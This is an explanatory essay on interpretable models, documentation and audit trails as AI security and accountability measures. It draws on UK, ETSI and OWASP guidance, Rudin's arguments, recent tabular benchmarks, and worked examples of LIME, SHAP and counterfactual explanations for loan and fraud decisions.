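# Interpretable models and documented decisions as security and accountability measures for deployed AI

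## What the practice is and what it is meant to achieve

Because AI systems are often hard to inspect, cyber security agencies recommend that developers prefer, where they can, models whose workings a person can follow, and that they keep a written record of how they built the system and what it does. Security guidance usually presents these two measures together. Understanding a system should help people spot its faults sooner, and the records should let them find out afterwards what went wrong and who is responsible. The advice covers a bank's fraud detector as well as a chatbot that runs on a large language model.

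### What the guidance asks for

The UK and European texts now in use build on *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in November 2023 with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and agencies from sixteen other countries. The agencies list six things for a provider (the organisation that builds or supplies an AI system) to weigh when it picks a model. One is whether the provider can interpret and explain the model's outputs, for example for debugging, audit or regulatory compliance. They add that "there may be benefits to using simpler, more transparent models" in place of large ones that are harder to interpret. The agencies give no further advice on this point, leave the choice to the provider, and cite no study in support of the advice.

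The agencies are firmer about documentation. They say a provider should document how it creates, operates and retires its models, datasets and system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model before users interact with it). The documentation should cover where the training data came from, what the system is for, its limits, how it might fail and how often someone should review it. It should also include cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file that change if anyone alters the file. The agencies suggest using model cards and data cards, which are structured summaries of a model or dataset, and software bills of materials, which list the components in a piece of software. They write that comprehensive documentation "supports transparency and accountability", but the footnote cites a Japanese ministry's guide to introducing software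 bills of materials, which is weak support for a claim about holding people accountable for what an AI system does.

The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (January 2025) turned much of this into numbered provisions, with "shall" marking a requirement of the Code and "should" a recommendation. Most of the documentation provisions are requirements. Developers shall create an audit trail covering the operation and life cycle of models, datasets and prompts, to support security audits and incident response. They shall also document how they obtained any public training data, because an attacker may have poisoned it (corrupted it on purpose) and the developer will probably discover this only after training, if at all. The Code only recommends logging changes to system prompts and passing the documentation on to the organisations that will run the system.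 The latter is an odd thing to leave optional, because those organisations need the documentation in order to use it.

Explainability is also only weakly recommended, as one example of how to meet a "should" provision. Developers should make it easy for people to assess the outputs they are responsible for, for example by making those outputs explainable or interpretable.

The government intended the Code as the basis for a global standard at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. ETSI published a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted a full European Standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies then had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) and withdraw any conflicting national standard. The version from Estonia's standards body, EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security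 Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), took effect on 31 December 2025, and EVS lists no directive or regulation behind it. ETSI kept the Code's provisions on audit trails, documentation and explainable outputs, with the same grading. It also requires "System Operators" (organisations that run an AI system) to log system and user actions for use in investigating incidents. None of the standard's mandatory requirements concerns whether a person can read the model, so a developer could meet them all with a model that nobody understands, provided the required documentation is in place.

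OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes free guidance on software security, maintains an open catalogue of AI threats and controls called the AI Exchange. The catalogue has more than 300 pages and contributes to international and EU standards, according to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*. OWASP's *General controls* says that organisations have to ask, as part of risk analysis, whether they can provide the required transparency into how the AI works. OWASP also lists AI transparency and explainability as controls, alongside human oversight, in a group that limits the effects of unwanted behaviour. On that classification, they reduce the damage after a model misbehaves, whether because of an attacker or because the model was simply wrong, but do little to keep an attacker out. OWASP groups logging with the defences against malicious inputs. Its *Input threats* advises logging the date,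 time and user together with inputs, outputs and system behaviour, partly so that a security team can reconstruct an incident.

### The terms

These documents use "explainable" and "interpretable" almost as synonyms. Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, commissioned by the UK government to accompany the Code, defines explainability as a system's ability to provide "human-understandable insights into its decision-making process". That definition covers both a points score that a clerk could add up by hand and a plausible story that a second program produces afterwards about a neural network. The two go wrong in different ways, so they need different names. The examples here use an invented version of one of the guide's scenarios, a detector of fraudulent payments.

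An interpretable model is one whose actual computation a competent person can read and follow. For example, an interpretable fraud detector might add three points for a new payee, two for a foreign address and four for an unusually large sum, and flag any payment that reaches six points.

A complex model is one whose computation no person can follow in full. For example, a bank might average the predictions of 800 decision trees, which are branching sequences of yes-or-no tests. An analyst could read any one of the trees, but nobody can keep track of their combined effect.

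A post hoc explanation is an account of a complex model's output, produced by a separate method after the model is built. For example, the method might attribute most of a payment's high score to the new payee. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. If none of the 800 trees tested the payee, that explanation is unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible to the analyst. The points score avoids this problem because the bank can provide the computation itself.

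Model documentation is a written account that covers a model or system's purpose, data, tests, limits, components and versions, and the people responsible for it. The bank's file might state that the bank trained the detector only on personal accounts, never tested it on business accounts, and made the head of payments responsible for it. A decision record is stored evidence about one decision or action. It includes the input, the model version, the output, the reasons given, any human involvement and the time. One entry might show that version 2.3 scored a payment at seven and flagged it at 14:02, and that an analyst released it at 14:20.

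An audit trail is an ordered set of such records and related events from which someone can reconstruct what happened. The Code uses the term more loosely, mainly for the history of a system's design and maintenance. A developer could keep a complete audit trail in that sense and still have no record of why the detector stopped a particular payment.

### Security and accountability

OWASP defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, and counts manipulating a model's behaviour as a kind of modification. Security in this sense involves an adversary, or at least someone doing what they have no right to do. Accountability means being able to establish what happened and who answers for it, even when there is no adversary. A bank that freezes the wrong customer's account by mistake has not had a security incident, but it still owes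 the customer an answer. A fraud detector might also withstand every fraudster who probes it, yet leave the bank unable to tell that customer why it froze the account.

The guidance from NCSC and its partners combines security and accountability. It gives debugging, audit and regulatory compliance as the three uses for interpretability. Audit and regulatory compliance serve accountability, and debugging serves security only when an attacker could exploit the bug.

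The distinction matters because a measure can serve one aim while undermining the other. A list of reasons helps a customer contest a refusal, but also helps a fraudster learn which details to change next time. For this reason, another OWASP control has operators hide a model's confidence scores. Records carry a similar risk. Under the 2023 guidelines, providers should treat logs as sensitive data. OWASP lists model documentation among the assets a security programme must protect, including by training engineers not to leave it lying around.

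The people who want to understand a system are also after different things:

| Who | What they want to know | What would tell them | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Has the model learned something wrong? | The computation itself, or a faithful explanation of it, and test results | Security |
| Security team | Has someone tampered with the model, or is someone probing it? | Version history, hashes, logs of inputs and outputs | Security |
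| Reviewer, who confirms or overrides an output | Is this particular output wrong? | A reason that they can check in the time they have | Both |
| Affected person | Why did the decision go against me, and can I contest it? | A plain reason, and somebody to appeal to | Accountability |
| Auditor | Did the organisation do what it claims to have done? | Documentation and decision records that nobody could quietly rewrite | Accountability |

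A single explanation is unlikely to serve all five. NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, a companion to the 2023 guidelines, similarly says that a provider should tailor what it shows to ordinary users, maintenance engineers and administrators, because each needs a different level of detail.

The security texts provide least for the people affected by AI decisions. Some of these people have a legal right to reasons, but the UK government's Code barely has a category for them. Its five groups are developers, system operators, data custodians, end-users and "affected entities", which it defines as individuals and technologies that are "not directly affected" by AI systems or by decisions based on their output. On a literal reading, a customer who never uses the detector but whose payment it blocks belongs to none of these groups. This is probably a drafting error, though ETSI copied it into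 the European Standard.

### The chain of assumptions

The NCSC principles contain the fullest explanation of why this practice should work. NCSC argues that to validate a model for security, a team must understand and be able to explain its behaviour. The team can then detect anomalies, better predict how the model will react to inputs unlike its training data, and judge where outside rules are needed to constrain its output. NCSC therefore tells developers to start with "highly interpretable techniques where possible" and to justify anything more complex. It says this choice may involve a trade-off between interpretability and predictive power, which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes for many high-stakes decisions.

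NCSC also argues for smaller models, for reasons that are easy to confuse with the case for readable ones. A model with more capacity than its data can support is more likely to memorise its training data, gives attackers room to hide malware, and may behave unreliably over a wider range of inputs. These risks do not depend on whether anyone inspects the model. One of NCSC's suggestions is pruning, which removes unnecessary parts of a neural network after training and makes it smaller without making it readable. Evidence that smaller models are safer therefore does not show that reading a model makes it safer.

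The security argument for interpretable models is that a person who can read a model will see its faults, and someone will then act on them. But the developer may never look, may look and miss the fault, or may see it and lack the authority to delay a release.

Experiments with planted faults would provide good evidence that readers see faults. Researchers would give some engineers a readable model, others a complex model with post hoc explanations, and others only the test results, and then count how many in each group found the fault and how many reported faults that did not exist. A demonstration in which researchers use their own method to find a fault they already knew about is weaker evidence. Evidence that people act on faults would come from deployments in which someone saw a fault and then corrected or withdrew the model, or from trials in which reviewers overruled wrong outputs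 more often than right ones. The guidance also relies on an unstated assumption that correcting a model makes it more secure. Researchers could test this by attacking the system before and after the correction and comparing how often the attacks succeed.

The argument for records is similar. If an organisation records its decisions, someone can reconstruct them and someone can be held accountable for them. NCSC supports part of this argument by pointing out that datasets and models change constantly, which makes it hard to tell a malicious change from a routine update. If the provider tracks who changed what and when, it can find the malicious change and roll back to a version it trusts. NCSC also wants every dataset and model to have a named owner. These arguments are mainly about recovering from a compromise. They only partly cover individual decisions, because a model's complete history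 does not include the inputs it received.

A fair test of reconstruction would be to give people the records from a sample of old decisions they had no part in making, and count how many outcomes they can reproduce and explain from the records alone. A second round, after someone has secretly altered or deleted a few entries, would show whether anyone notices the changes.

The last step, getting a person to answer for a reconstructed decision, is the hardest to test because it depends on managers, courts and regulators at least as much as on the records. Useful evidence would include reversed decisions, compensation, penalties or system changes that someone can trace to what the records contained, ideally compared with outcomes at organisations that kept poor records. The number of completed model cards measures effort and endorsements measure popularity, but neither is evidence that the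 practice works. For example, 80% of respondents endorsed the UK government's plans in its 2024 consultation.

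## Models simple enough to read, and what they cost in accuracy

The NCSC advises developers to start with an interpretable model. The best-known types include points scores, short rule lists, decision trees and additive models. They work on tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns, such as loan applications or payment logs.

### How a readable model reaches a decision

A logistic points score adds up weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Suppose a lender uses this invented formula:

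log-odds of default = −2.0 + 0.8 × missed payments + 1.5 if debt exceeds 40% of income − 0.1 × years in job

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Zero means an even chance, and a positive number means default is more likely than not. Take an applicant with two missed payments, high debt and three years in the same job. The lender starts at −2.0, adds 1.6 for the missed payments and 1.5 for the debt, and subtracts 0.3 for the years in the job, which gives log-odds of 0.8. The formula 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) converts this to a 69% risk of default. The lender's limit is 50%, so it refuses the loan.

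A clerk could reach the same decisions with whole numbers by adding 8 points for each missed payment and 15 for high debt, subtracting 1 for each year in the job, and refusing anyone who scores above 20. The applicant scores 28 and would be refused.

Anyone who reads the formula can check the direction and size of each weight. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, and high debt multiplies them by about 4.5. The reader can also see what the lender left out, such as savings, and look for cases where the formula gives silly results. For someone with 40 years in the same job, the formula subtracts 4.0, which cancels out five missed payments. The lender probably didn't intend this, but it follows from giving every year the same weight.

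A rule list is a series of if-then rules that the computer tries in order, stopping at the first one that fits. A lender, for example, might refuse anyone with high debt and at least two missed payments, then refuse anyone else who has missed four or more, and lend to everyone else. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a real example, which the CORELS algorithm learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A reader can work out exactly who falls under each rule and object to it. For instance, this list predicts an arrest for every 19-year-old man, including those with no record.

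CORELS searches for the list that minimises this sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

λ is the penalty for each extra rule. If the developer sets it to 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. This keeps the list short without manual pruning.

In a decision tree, each answer determines which question comes next. A tree with three levels of yes-or-no questions has at most eight endings, and a reader can check them all. With 20 levels it could have over a million, so not every decision tree is readable.

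A generalised additive model keeps the adding-up but replaces the fixed weights with curves. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes it as a sum of "shape functions", each of which depends on one input:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, which for a loan is the probability of default. The function g converts it to the scale on which the model adds its terms, here the log-odds. β₀ is the starting value, and each f is a shape function. The loan formula is the special case where every shape function is a straight line or a single step. With a more flexible curve, the effect of years in the job could grow for five years and then stay flat, which would solve the problem of the 40-year employee. The reader checks a graph for each input. To reconstruct one decision, they look up the applicant's value on each graph and add the results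 to β₀.

A plain additive model cannot give high debt more weight for someone who has already missed payments. To capture this, developers can add terms that depend on two inputs at once, and a reader can inspect each term as a coloured grid. According to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, these pairwise terms substantially improve accuracy while leaving the model interpretable.

The explainable boosting machine (EBM), developed at Microsoft Research, is an additive model of this kind. It uses boosting, which builds many small decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Ordinary boosted trees are hard to read because each tree can mix several inputs. The EBM algorithm restricts each tree to one input, so all the trees that use years in the job add up to a single curve. It repeats this on random samples of the data and averages the results, then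 looks for pairs of inputs to add as joint terms. According to the project's description, reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, experts can edit the finished model. For example, a credit officer could flatten a curve by hand.

None of this shows that people who can read a model catch more of its mistakes.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, organisations should build interpretable models instead of explaining complex ones afterwards. She mainly disputes the belief that interpretable models must be less accurate, which she calls a myth. When the data are structured and the features (the input variables) are meaningful, she says, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers and much simpler ones.

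Her best-known example compares the three-rule list from Broward County with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate how likely someone is to reoffend. COMPAS takes more than 130 inputs, and its owner keeps the formula secret. The rule list uses age, prior offences and, optionally, sex. On the Broward County data, the two had similar rates of true and false positives and negatives.

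This is strong evidence against COMPAS, but weaker evidence that accuracy and readability never conflict. Experts designed COMPAS around surveys, and it is not a machine learning model. Going by its documentation, Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if the company published it. We can therefore learn little from the comparison about how a strong complex model would have done. For evidence on that question, she relies on other recidivism research, in which standard machine learning tools and interpretable ones were about equally accurate across many crime types and definitions of reoffending.

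Rudin gives two examples from her own work that bear more directly on complex models. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead. She reports that interpretable models did just as well as the black boxes on FICO's data, and her team's model won the competition's FICO Recognition Prize. The other example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results improved accuracy more, because it helped the team find and correct problems in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from.

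She also offers a theoretical reason to expect accurate readable models in many fields. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set is the set of all models whose error is within some small margin of the best model's error:

error(f) ≤ error(best model) + ε

The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Because any dataset is finite, many models usually fit it about equally well while disagreeing about individual cases. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably contains some that simpler functions can approximate closely, so it probably contains simple models too.

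I would treat this as a reason to look for a readable model, but it is far from a guarantee that one exists. Rudin says she "suspects" that large Rashomon sets are common, and adds that the simple models in them may be hard to find. The argument also depends on how much accuracy the user is willing to lose. A lender who accepts a two-point loss has more models to choose from than one who accepts none.

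If the equally accurate models in a Rashomon set disagree about individuals, whether our applicant gets the loan may depend on which model the lender happened to pick. This complicates accountability, because reading the model shows how it produced the refusal, but not why the lender chose it over an equally accurate one that would have approved the loan. Rudin sees the choice as an advantage, because experts can pick the model that makes most sense to them. Because the lender has this choice, its documentation should include how it chose.

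### How large the gap is now

The claim that simple models predict nearly as well as complex ones predates Rudin's essay. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites work by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reached more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. The paper recommends starting with linear models and trees, moving to additive models and then more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step.

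In a broader test, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned all the models extensively, for a total of 68,500 model runs, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. This rules out the claim that every gain in readability reduces accuracy, but the more readable models could still be modestly less accurate on average.

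Larger benchmarks since then do show that simple models are less accurate, and the gap has grown as the best complex models have improved. *TabArena* (2025) introduced a public leaderboard for tabular prediction that developers keep adding to. By the end of October 2026 it covered 51 datasets and 99 methods, including the EBM. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026) reproduce the full rankings in *TabAbax*. They also have a competing model, but it is not among the five below.

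| Method | Can a person read it? | Elo rating | Improvability | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5, default | No | 1,859 | 7.6% | 0.92 |
| CatBoost, tuned | No | 1,389 | 16.9% | 0.59 |
| EBM, tuned | Yes, with few enough inputs | 1,220 | 21.2% | 0.41 |
| Random forest, tuned | No | 1,138 | 23.4% | 0.33 |
| Linear model, tuned | Yes, with few enough inputs | 949 | 34.6% | 0.17 |

CatBoost is a widely used boosted-tree method, and a random forest averages many trees built independently. Elo, the chess rating system, is used here to rate methods by how often they predict better than one another across datasets. Under the usual formula, CatBoost's 169-point lead over the EBM means it should do better on about 73% of datasets. Elo ignores the size of each win, so improvability is a more useful measure of the accuracy lost. It is the average percentage by which a method's error would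 fall if it matched the best method on each dataset. CatBoost and the EBM are only about four percentage points apart on that measure, and the EBM beats the random forest, which is not humanly readable. A plain linear model loses much more accuracy than the EBM does.

TabPFN-3.5 is well ahead of all of them. Under the Elo formula, it should beat the tuned EBM on about 97% of datasets. It is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a huge number of tables, many or all of them synthetic. A lender would give it past loans with known outcomes and the new application, and it would produce a prediction in one pass, with no training on the lender's data. It is even harder to read than boosted trees because there is no separate loan model to inspect, and the prediction depends on both the network's parameters and the past loans the lender supplied.

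The change is recent. In one *TabArena* results table from June 2025, tuned and combined CatBoost models had an improvability of 7.6%, and an earlier version of TabPFN had 8.3%. In the late-2026 rankings, the same CatBoost setup has 16.7%. The two tables may not cover the same datasets, but the most likely explanation is that the best methods improved while CatBoost did not. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developers' own report, gives tuned CatBoost an Elo of 1,382, close to the figure above. It also puts CatBoost's improvability at 18.4% on the 36 smallest datasets, compared with 16.3% overall, so the newer models seem to help most when data are scarce.

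*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (Baesens, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 methods on 14 datasets of loan defaults, which are closer to our lender's situation. The measure was AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. TabPFN-3 averaged 0.764 and CatBoost 0.750, so out of 1,000 such pairs, TabPFN-3 would put about 14 more in the right order than CatBoost.

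They tested logistic regression, the method behind our loan formula, but not additive models. In an experiment that cut nine of the datasets down to 750 loans each, logistic regression scored 0.673, CatBoost 0.677 and TabPFN-3 0.700. With so little data, the readable model is almost as accurate as boosted trees, but it ranks about 27 fewer pairs in 1,000 correctly than the foundation model.

Logistic regression also predicted the overall default rate more accurately, which AUC does not measure. Baesens and colleagues found that, averaged across the datasets, its predicted rate was within 0.08 percentage points of the true rate. TabPFN-3 predicted too few defaults on all 14 datasets, by 1.42 points on average, and CatBoost predicted too many, by an average of 1.27 points. A bank can correct this kind of error afterwards, and it matters more when the bank uses the predictions to decide how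 much money to hold against losses than when it only needs to rank applicants.

Rudin wrote that no algorithm clearly dominated on structured data, but these results show that this is no longer true of average performance in 2026. Additive models are still only slightly less accurate than boosted trees, the strongest common choice when she wrote, and may match them on a particular dataset. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026) warns that average rankings, though good for picking a robust default, can hide models that do exceptionally well on particular problems. Developers therefore need to measure the difference in accuracy on their own data.

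Benchmarks also fix the dataset in advance, so nobody can read a model, find a mistake in the data, fix it and try again. That process is part of Rudin's argument, and the New York project illustrates it. Leaving it out could make readable models look worse than they would be in practice. But the evidence for the size of its benefit is mostly Rudin's account of her own projects, and I would want to see someone else measure it.

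Most benchmarks also test models on data that resemble the training data, but an attacker has no reason to provide such data. BeyondArena, a related benchmark that Cheng and colleagues also report, includes tests that require predictions for later periods or new groups. On its 98 classification datasets, tuned linear models scored 918 and tuned random forests 940, a much smaller difference than in the table above. Neither benchmark includes an adversary, and because they use different datasets, the smaller difference is only a hint that simple models' disadvantage shrinks when conditions change.

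### Whether good test results are enough

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that validated performance can justify using an opaque tool in medicine. On this view, a hospital should care more about whether a diagnostic system works in careful tests than about whether doctors can follow its reasoning. If a complex model detects more cancers than a readable one, choosing the readable one would harm some patients.

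Doboszewski and Elder (2026) defend a similar view in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, using an example from astronomy. They draw on computational reliabilism, which Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma have applied to AI. Under this position, researchers may believe a system's results, even if nobody understands its inner workings, as long as the process behind them "yields, most of the time, trustworthy results". People already treat scientific instruments this way, and microscopes are the standard example.

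But Doboszewski and Elder say astronomers should trust an opaque method only where other methods provide independent checks on its results. They also warn that training data can be a bigger problem than the model. Some of the proposed imaging systems would learn from simulations of hot plasma around black holes, and astronomers do not fully understand those simulations either.

Whether that condition holds depends on the use. A hospital can often compare a diagnosis with a later biopsy. Our lender never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, so it can't tell which refusals were mistakes. Fraudsters change their behaviour in response to a bank's detector, so last year's test results may not show how well it catches fraud now.

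Rudin's essay contains several answers to London, though she does not reply directly. Her main answer is that people usually don't have to choose between accuracy and readability, because an equally accurate readable model exists. The recent benchmarks weaken this answer but don't refute it.

Another answer is that tests only cover situations in the database. Rudin describes a neural network for chest X-rays that picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. Such a model can test well at one hospital and fail at the next. She claims that with an interpretable model, or even an explained one, the problem "would never have gone unnoticed". But the researchers in her example did notice it while using a neural network, so the example supports inspection in general more than it supports readable models.

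Rudin's practical points seem stronger to me. People who use a model often have information that it leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges are unaware of this. If they could read the formula, they would know to consider it themselves. Complicated inputs also lead to mistakes that no validation study of the algorithm will find. If each input has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs would contain at least one error, compared with about 3% of forms with three inputs. The person concerned could also check three inputs.

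London's argument is also about which tools an organisation may use, and it leaves open what the organisation owes an individual. A bank can truthfully tell our applicant that its model is well validated, but this gives them no way to tell whether their refusal was a mistake.

### Where readability runs out

A model can have a simple form and still be too big to read. Rudin cites the old psychological estimate that people can handle seven things at once, plus or minus two. A points score with 500 inputs is easy to follow line by line, but nobody can keep all of it in mind. Pairwise terms make this worse, because an additive model with 100 inputs has 4,950 possible pairs. In the credit study, one microfinance dataset had 2,986 features.

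Individual decisions can be easy to explain even when the full model is long. Rudin describes models that refuse a loan if any one of a list of conditions holds, such as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent accounts. Even if the list has hundreds of entries, the bank only has to show the applicant the one that applied, though an auditor would still have to read the entire list.

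Correlated inputs can also make a visible weight misleading. Suppose that in our lender's data every missed payment led to exactly one late fee. The lender could give missed payments a weight of 0.8 and late fees 0, or use 0.4 and 0.4, or 1.5 and −0.7, and every score would stay the same. A reader of the last version might conclude that late fees make people more likely to repay. That reader would have understood the computation correctly but drawn a false conclusion about borrowers. Rudin acknowledges that correlated features can lead to very different models with the same performance, and leaves it to experts to choose the most sensible one.

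Readability also depends on meaningful inputs. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* points out that preparing the data can change the meaning of an input, for example its unit. In the credit study, whenever a dataset had more than 99 features left after cleaning, Baesens and colleagues compressed them into at most 99 principal components, each a weighted mixture of the original columns. A logistic regression on those components has visible weights, but a loan officer can't interpret a weight of 0.8 on component 14.

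Images are an extreme case because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin's colleagues have built neural networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, such a network compares the bird's head, throat and feathers with stored examples and adds up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary ones they are derived from. A person can read the final sum but not how the network scored two heads as similar, because a deep network learned that measure of similarity. The model is therefore only partly interpretable by the definition used here.

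Free text has the same difficulty. A score based on which words appear in a message is readable but ignores their order and context, while a neural network that takes context into account is not readable. The New York project, whose data included free-text trouble tickets, dealt with this by working on the inputs. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models with meaningful features constructed over several rounds. This works when someone knows in advance what to look for in the text, so it does not help much with a chatbot, which has to handle text that nobody anticipated.

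### The work a readable model takes

Whoever builds a readable model has to choose meaningful features, decide what "readable" means for the people who will use it, and question odd results. The mathematics is also harder, because finding the best whole-number weights for a points score is a difficult search problem. Rudin says that rounding the weights of a logistic regression tends to give inaccurate scores. One of her medical collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables by hand. He was helped by RiskSLIM, an algorithm that searches for the best whole-number weights directly. Algorithms of this kind can now solve problems with a moderate number of variables within minutes.

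*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For regression, where the model predicts a quantity, EBMs and a method that searches for short mathematical formulas were consistently the best. For classification, which includes most lending and fraud decisions, there was no stable ranking, and the characteristics of a dataset did not reliably predict which method would perform best, so a developer has to try several. Methods that aim for very small models also took significantly longer to train.

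A tabular foundation model requires much less of this work, which is a large part of its appeal. It needs no training on the lender's data and little or no tuning. Rudin admits that many organisations have no analysts who know how to build interpretable models, but argues that for high-stakes decisions the analysts' time costs less than a flawed model. That is probably true for society as a whole, but less clearly true for the company, which pays the analysts while much of the harm from a wrong decision falls on the applicant or the prisoner.

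To change these incentives, Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her weaker alternative would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurately interpretable methods perform on the same task. The weaker version seems more practical to me because a ban would lead to arguments about whether two models are "equally accurate", and companies could find plenty of support for their side in the recent benchmarks. A reporting duty would only require them to build a serious interpretable alternative and publish the difference in accuracy.

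## Explaining a complex model after it has been built

An organisation that keeps a complex model, because it is more accurate or just less work, can still attach a post hoc explanation to each output. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are among the best-known methods. In each, software feeds the model altered versions of an input, records how the output changes, and summarises the result. The software needs no access to the model's internals, so the same program can explain 800 decision trees or a neural network. Explanations that a language model gives for its own answers differ from these because the model itself writes them.

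### LIME

A model that is too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply around any one input. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which applies this idea by fitting a short linear formula to the model's behaviour near that input.

Suppose the lender has replaced its formula with a complex model that happens to treat our applicant the same way, giving a 69% risk of default. The user supplies the applicant's data, access to the model, and the number of inputs the explanation may mention. LIME makes a few thousand randomly altered copies of the applicant and gets the model's prediction for each. It then looks for the short linear formula that minimises this sum over all the copies:

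closeness to the applicant × (model's prediction − formula's prediction)²

The closeness term makes errors on near-copies count more than errors on distant ones. The output is a list of weights, which for this applicant might be 17 percentage points of risk for each missed payment, 36 for high debt and −2 for each year in the job. These weights hold only near the applicant. Using them to predict the risk with no missed payments and low debt would give −1%, but the model predicts 9%.

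LIME removes words from text and greys out patches of images. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what its explanations can show. If a model labels photos "retro" because of their sepia tone, no list of patches will reveal that. And if the model is far from linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear formula.

### SHAP

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. The members are the input features, and the earnings are the difference between this prediction and a base value, usually the model's average prediction. SHAP adds the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the prediction, and averages the changes over every possible order. The credit for feature i is its Shapley value:

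φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the full set of features, and the sum runs over every group S of features that leaves out i. f(S) is the model's prediction from only the features in S. The fraction is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Take a fraud detector with two features, a new payee (A) and a foreign address (B). A alone adds 10 points to the score, B alone adds 0, and both together add 40. With two features there are two orderings, so each difference has a weight of one half:

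φ_A = ½ × (10 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 0) = 25

φ_B = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (40 − 10) = 15

The credits add up to 40, as they should. But an analyst who sees 15 points for the foreign address would probably conclude that foreign addresses are suspicious in themselves, when B does nothing without A. A quite different detector gets the same explanation:

| | A alone | B alone | Both | Credit to A | Credit to B |
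|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only matters alongside A | 10 | 0 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| A and B simply add up | 25 | 15 | 40 | 25 | 15 |

If the analyst learns that the customer has paid this payee before, the score falls to 0 in the first detector and to 15 in the second. The analyst can't tell from the SHAP values which score to expect.

Lundberg and Lee prove that, among methods that give each feature a credit and add the credits up, only Shapley values have three properties. The credits sum to the prediction, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. These are sensible rules for dividing credit, but none of them guarantees that a feature's credit predicts what will happen if the feature changes.

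### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that would have received a different decision. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it as a way to explain automated decisions. To find one for a rejected applicant, software needs the applicant's data, access to the model and a measure of distance between applicants. It searches for the closest version of the data that the model would approve, although most programs return a close version that may not be the closest.

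With no missed payments, our applicant's risk falls from 69% to 31%, and the lender grants the loan. (One missed payment would put the risk at the 50% limit.) This explanation is easy to check, because anyone with access to the model can enter the altered data and see the decision change. But it is incomplete, because the lender would also have approved the applicant with debt below 40% of income, at a risk of 33%, or with 12 years in the job instead of three, at 48%. Which of these changes is "closest" depends on how the distance measure weighs two missed payments against nine years of work, and whoever sets up the software chooses those weights.

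### Why an explanation can be unfaithful

SHAP values depend on the baseline, the group of cases used to calculate the average. For a linear formula with independent inputs, Lundberg and Lee show that a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline average. In the lender's formula, each missed payment has a weight of 0.8 on the log-odds scale, and the applicant has missed two. If the lender's customers have missed 0.5 payments on average, the SHAP value is 0.8 × (2 − 0.5) = +1.2. If the lender instead compares the applicant with other people it refused, who average three missed payments, the value is 0.8 × (2 − 3) = −0.8, and the missed payments appear to count in the applicant's favour. Both values are correct for their baselines, so an explanation that leaves out the baseline is hard to interpret.

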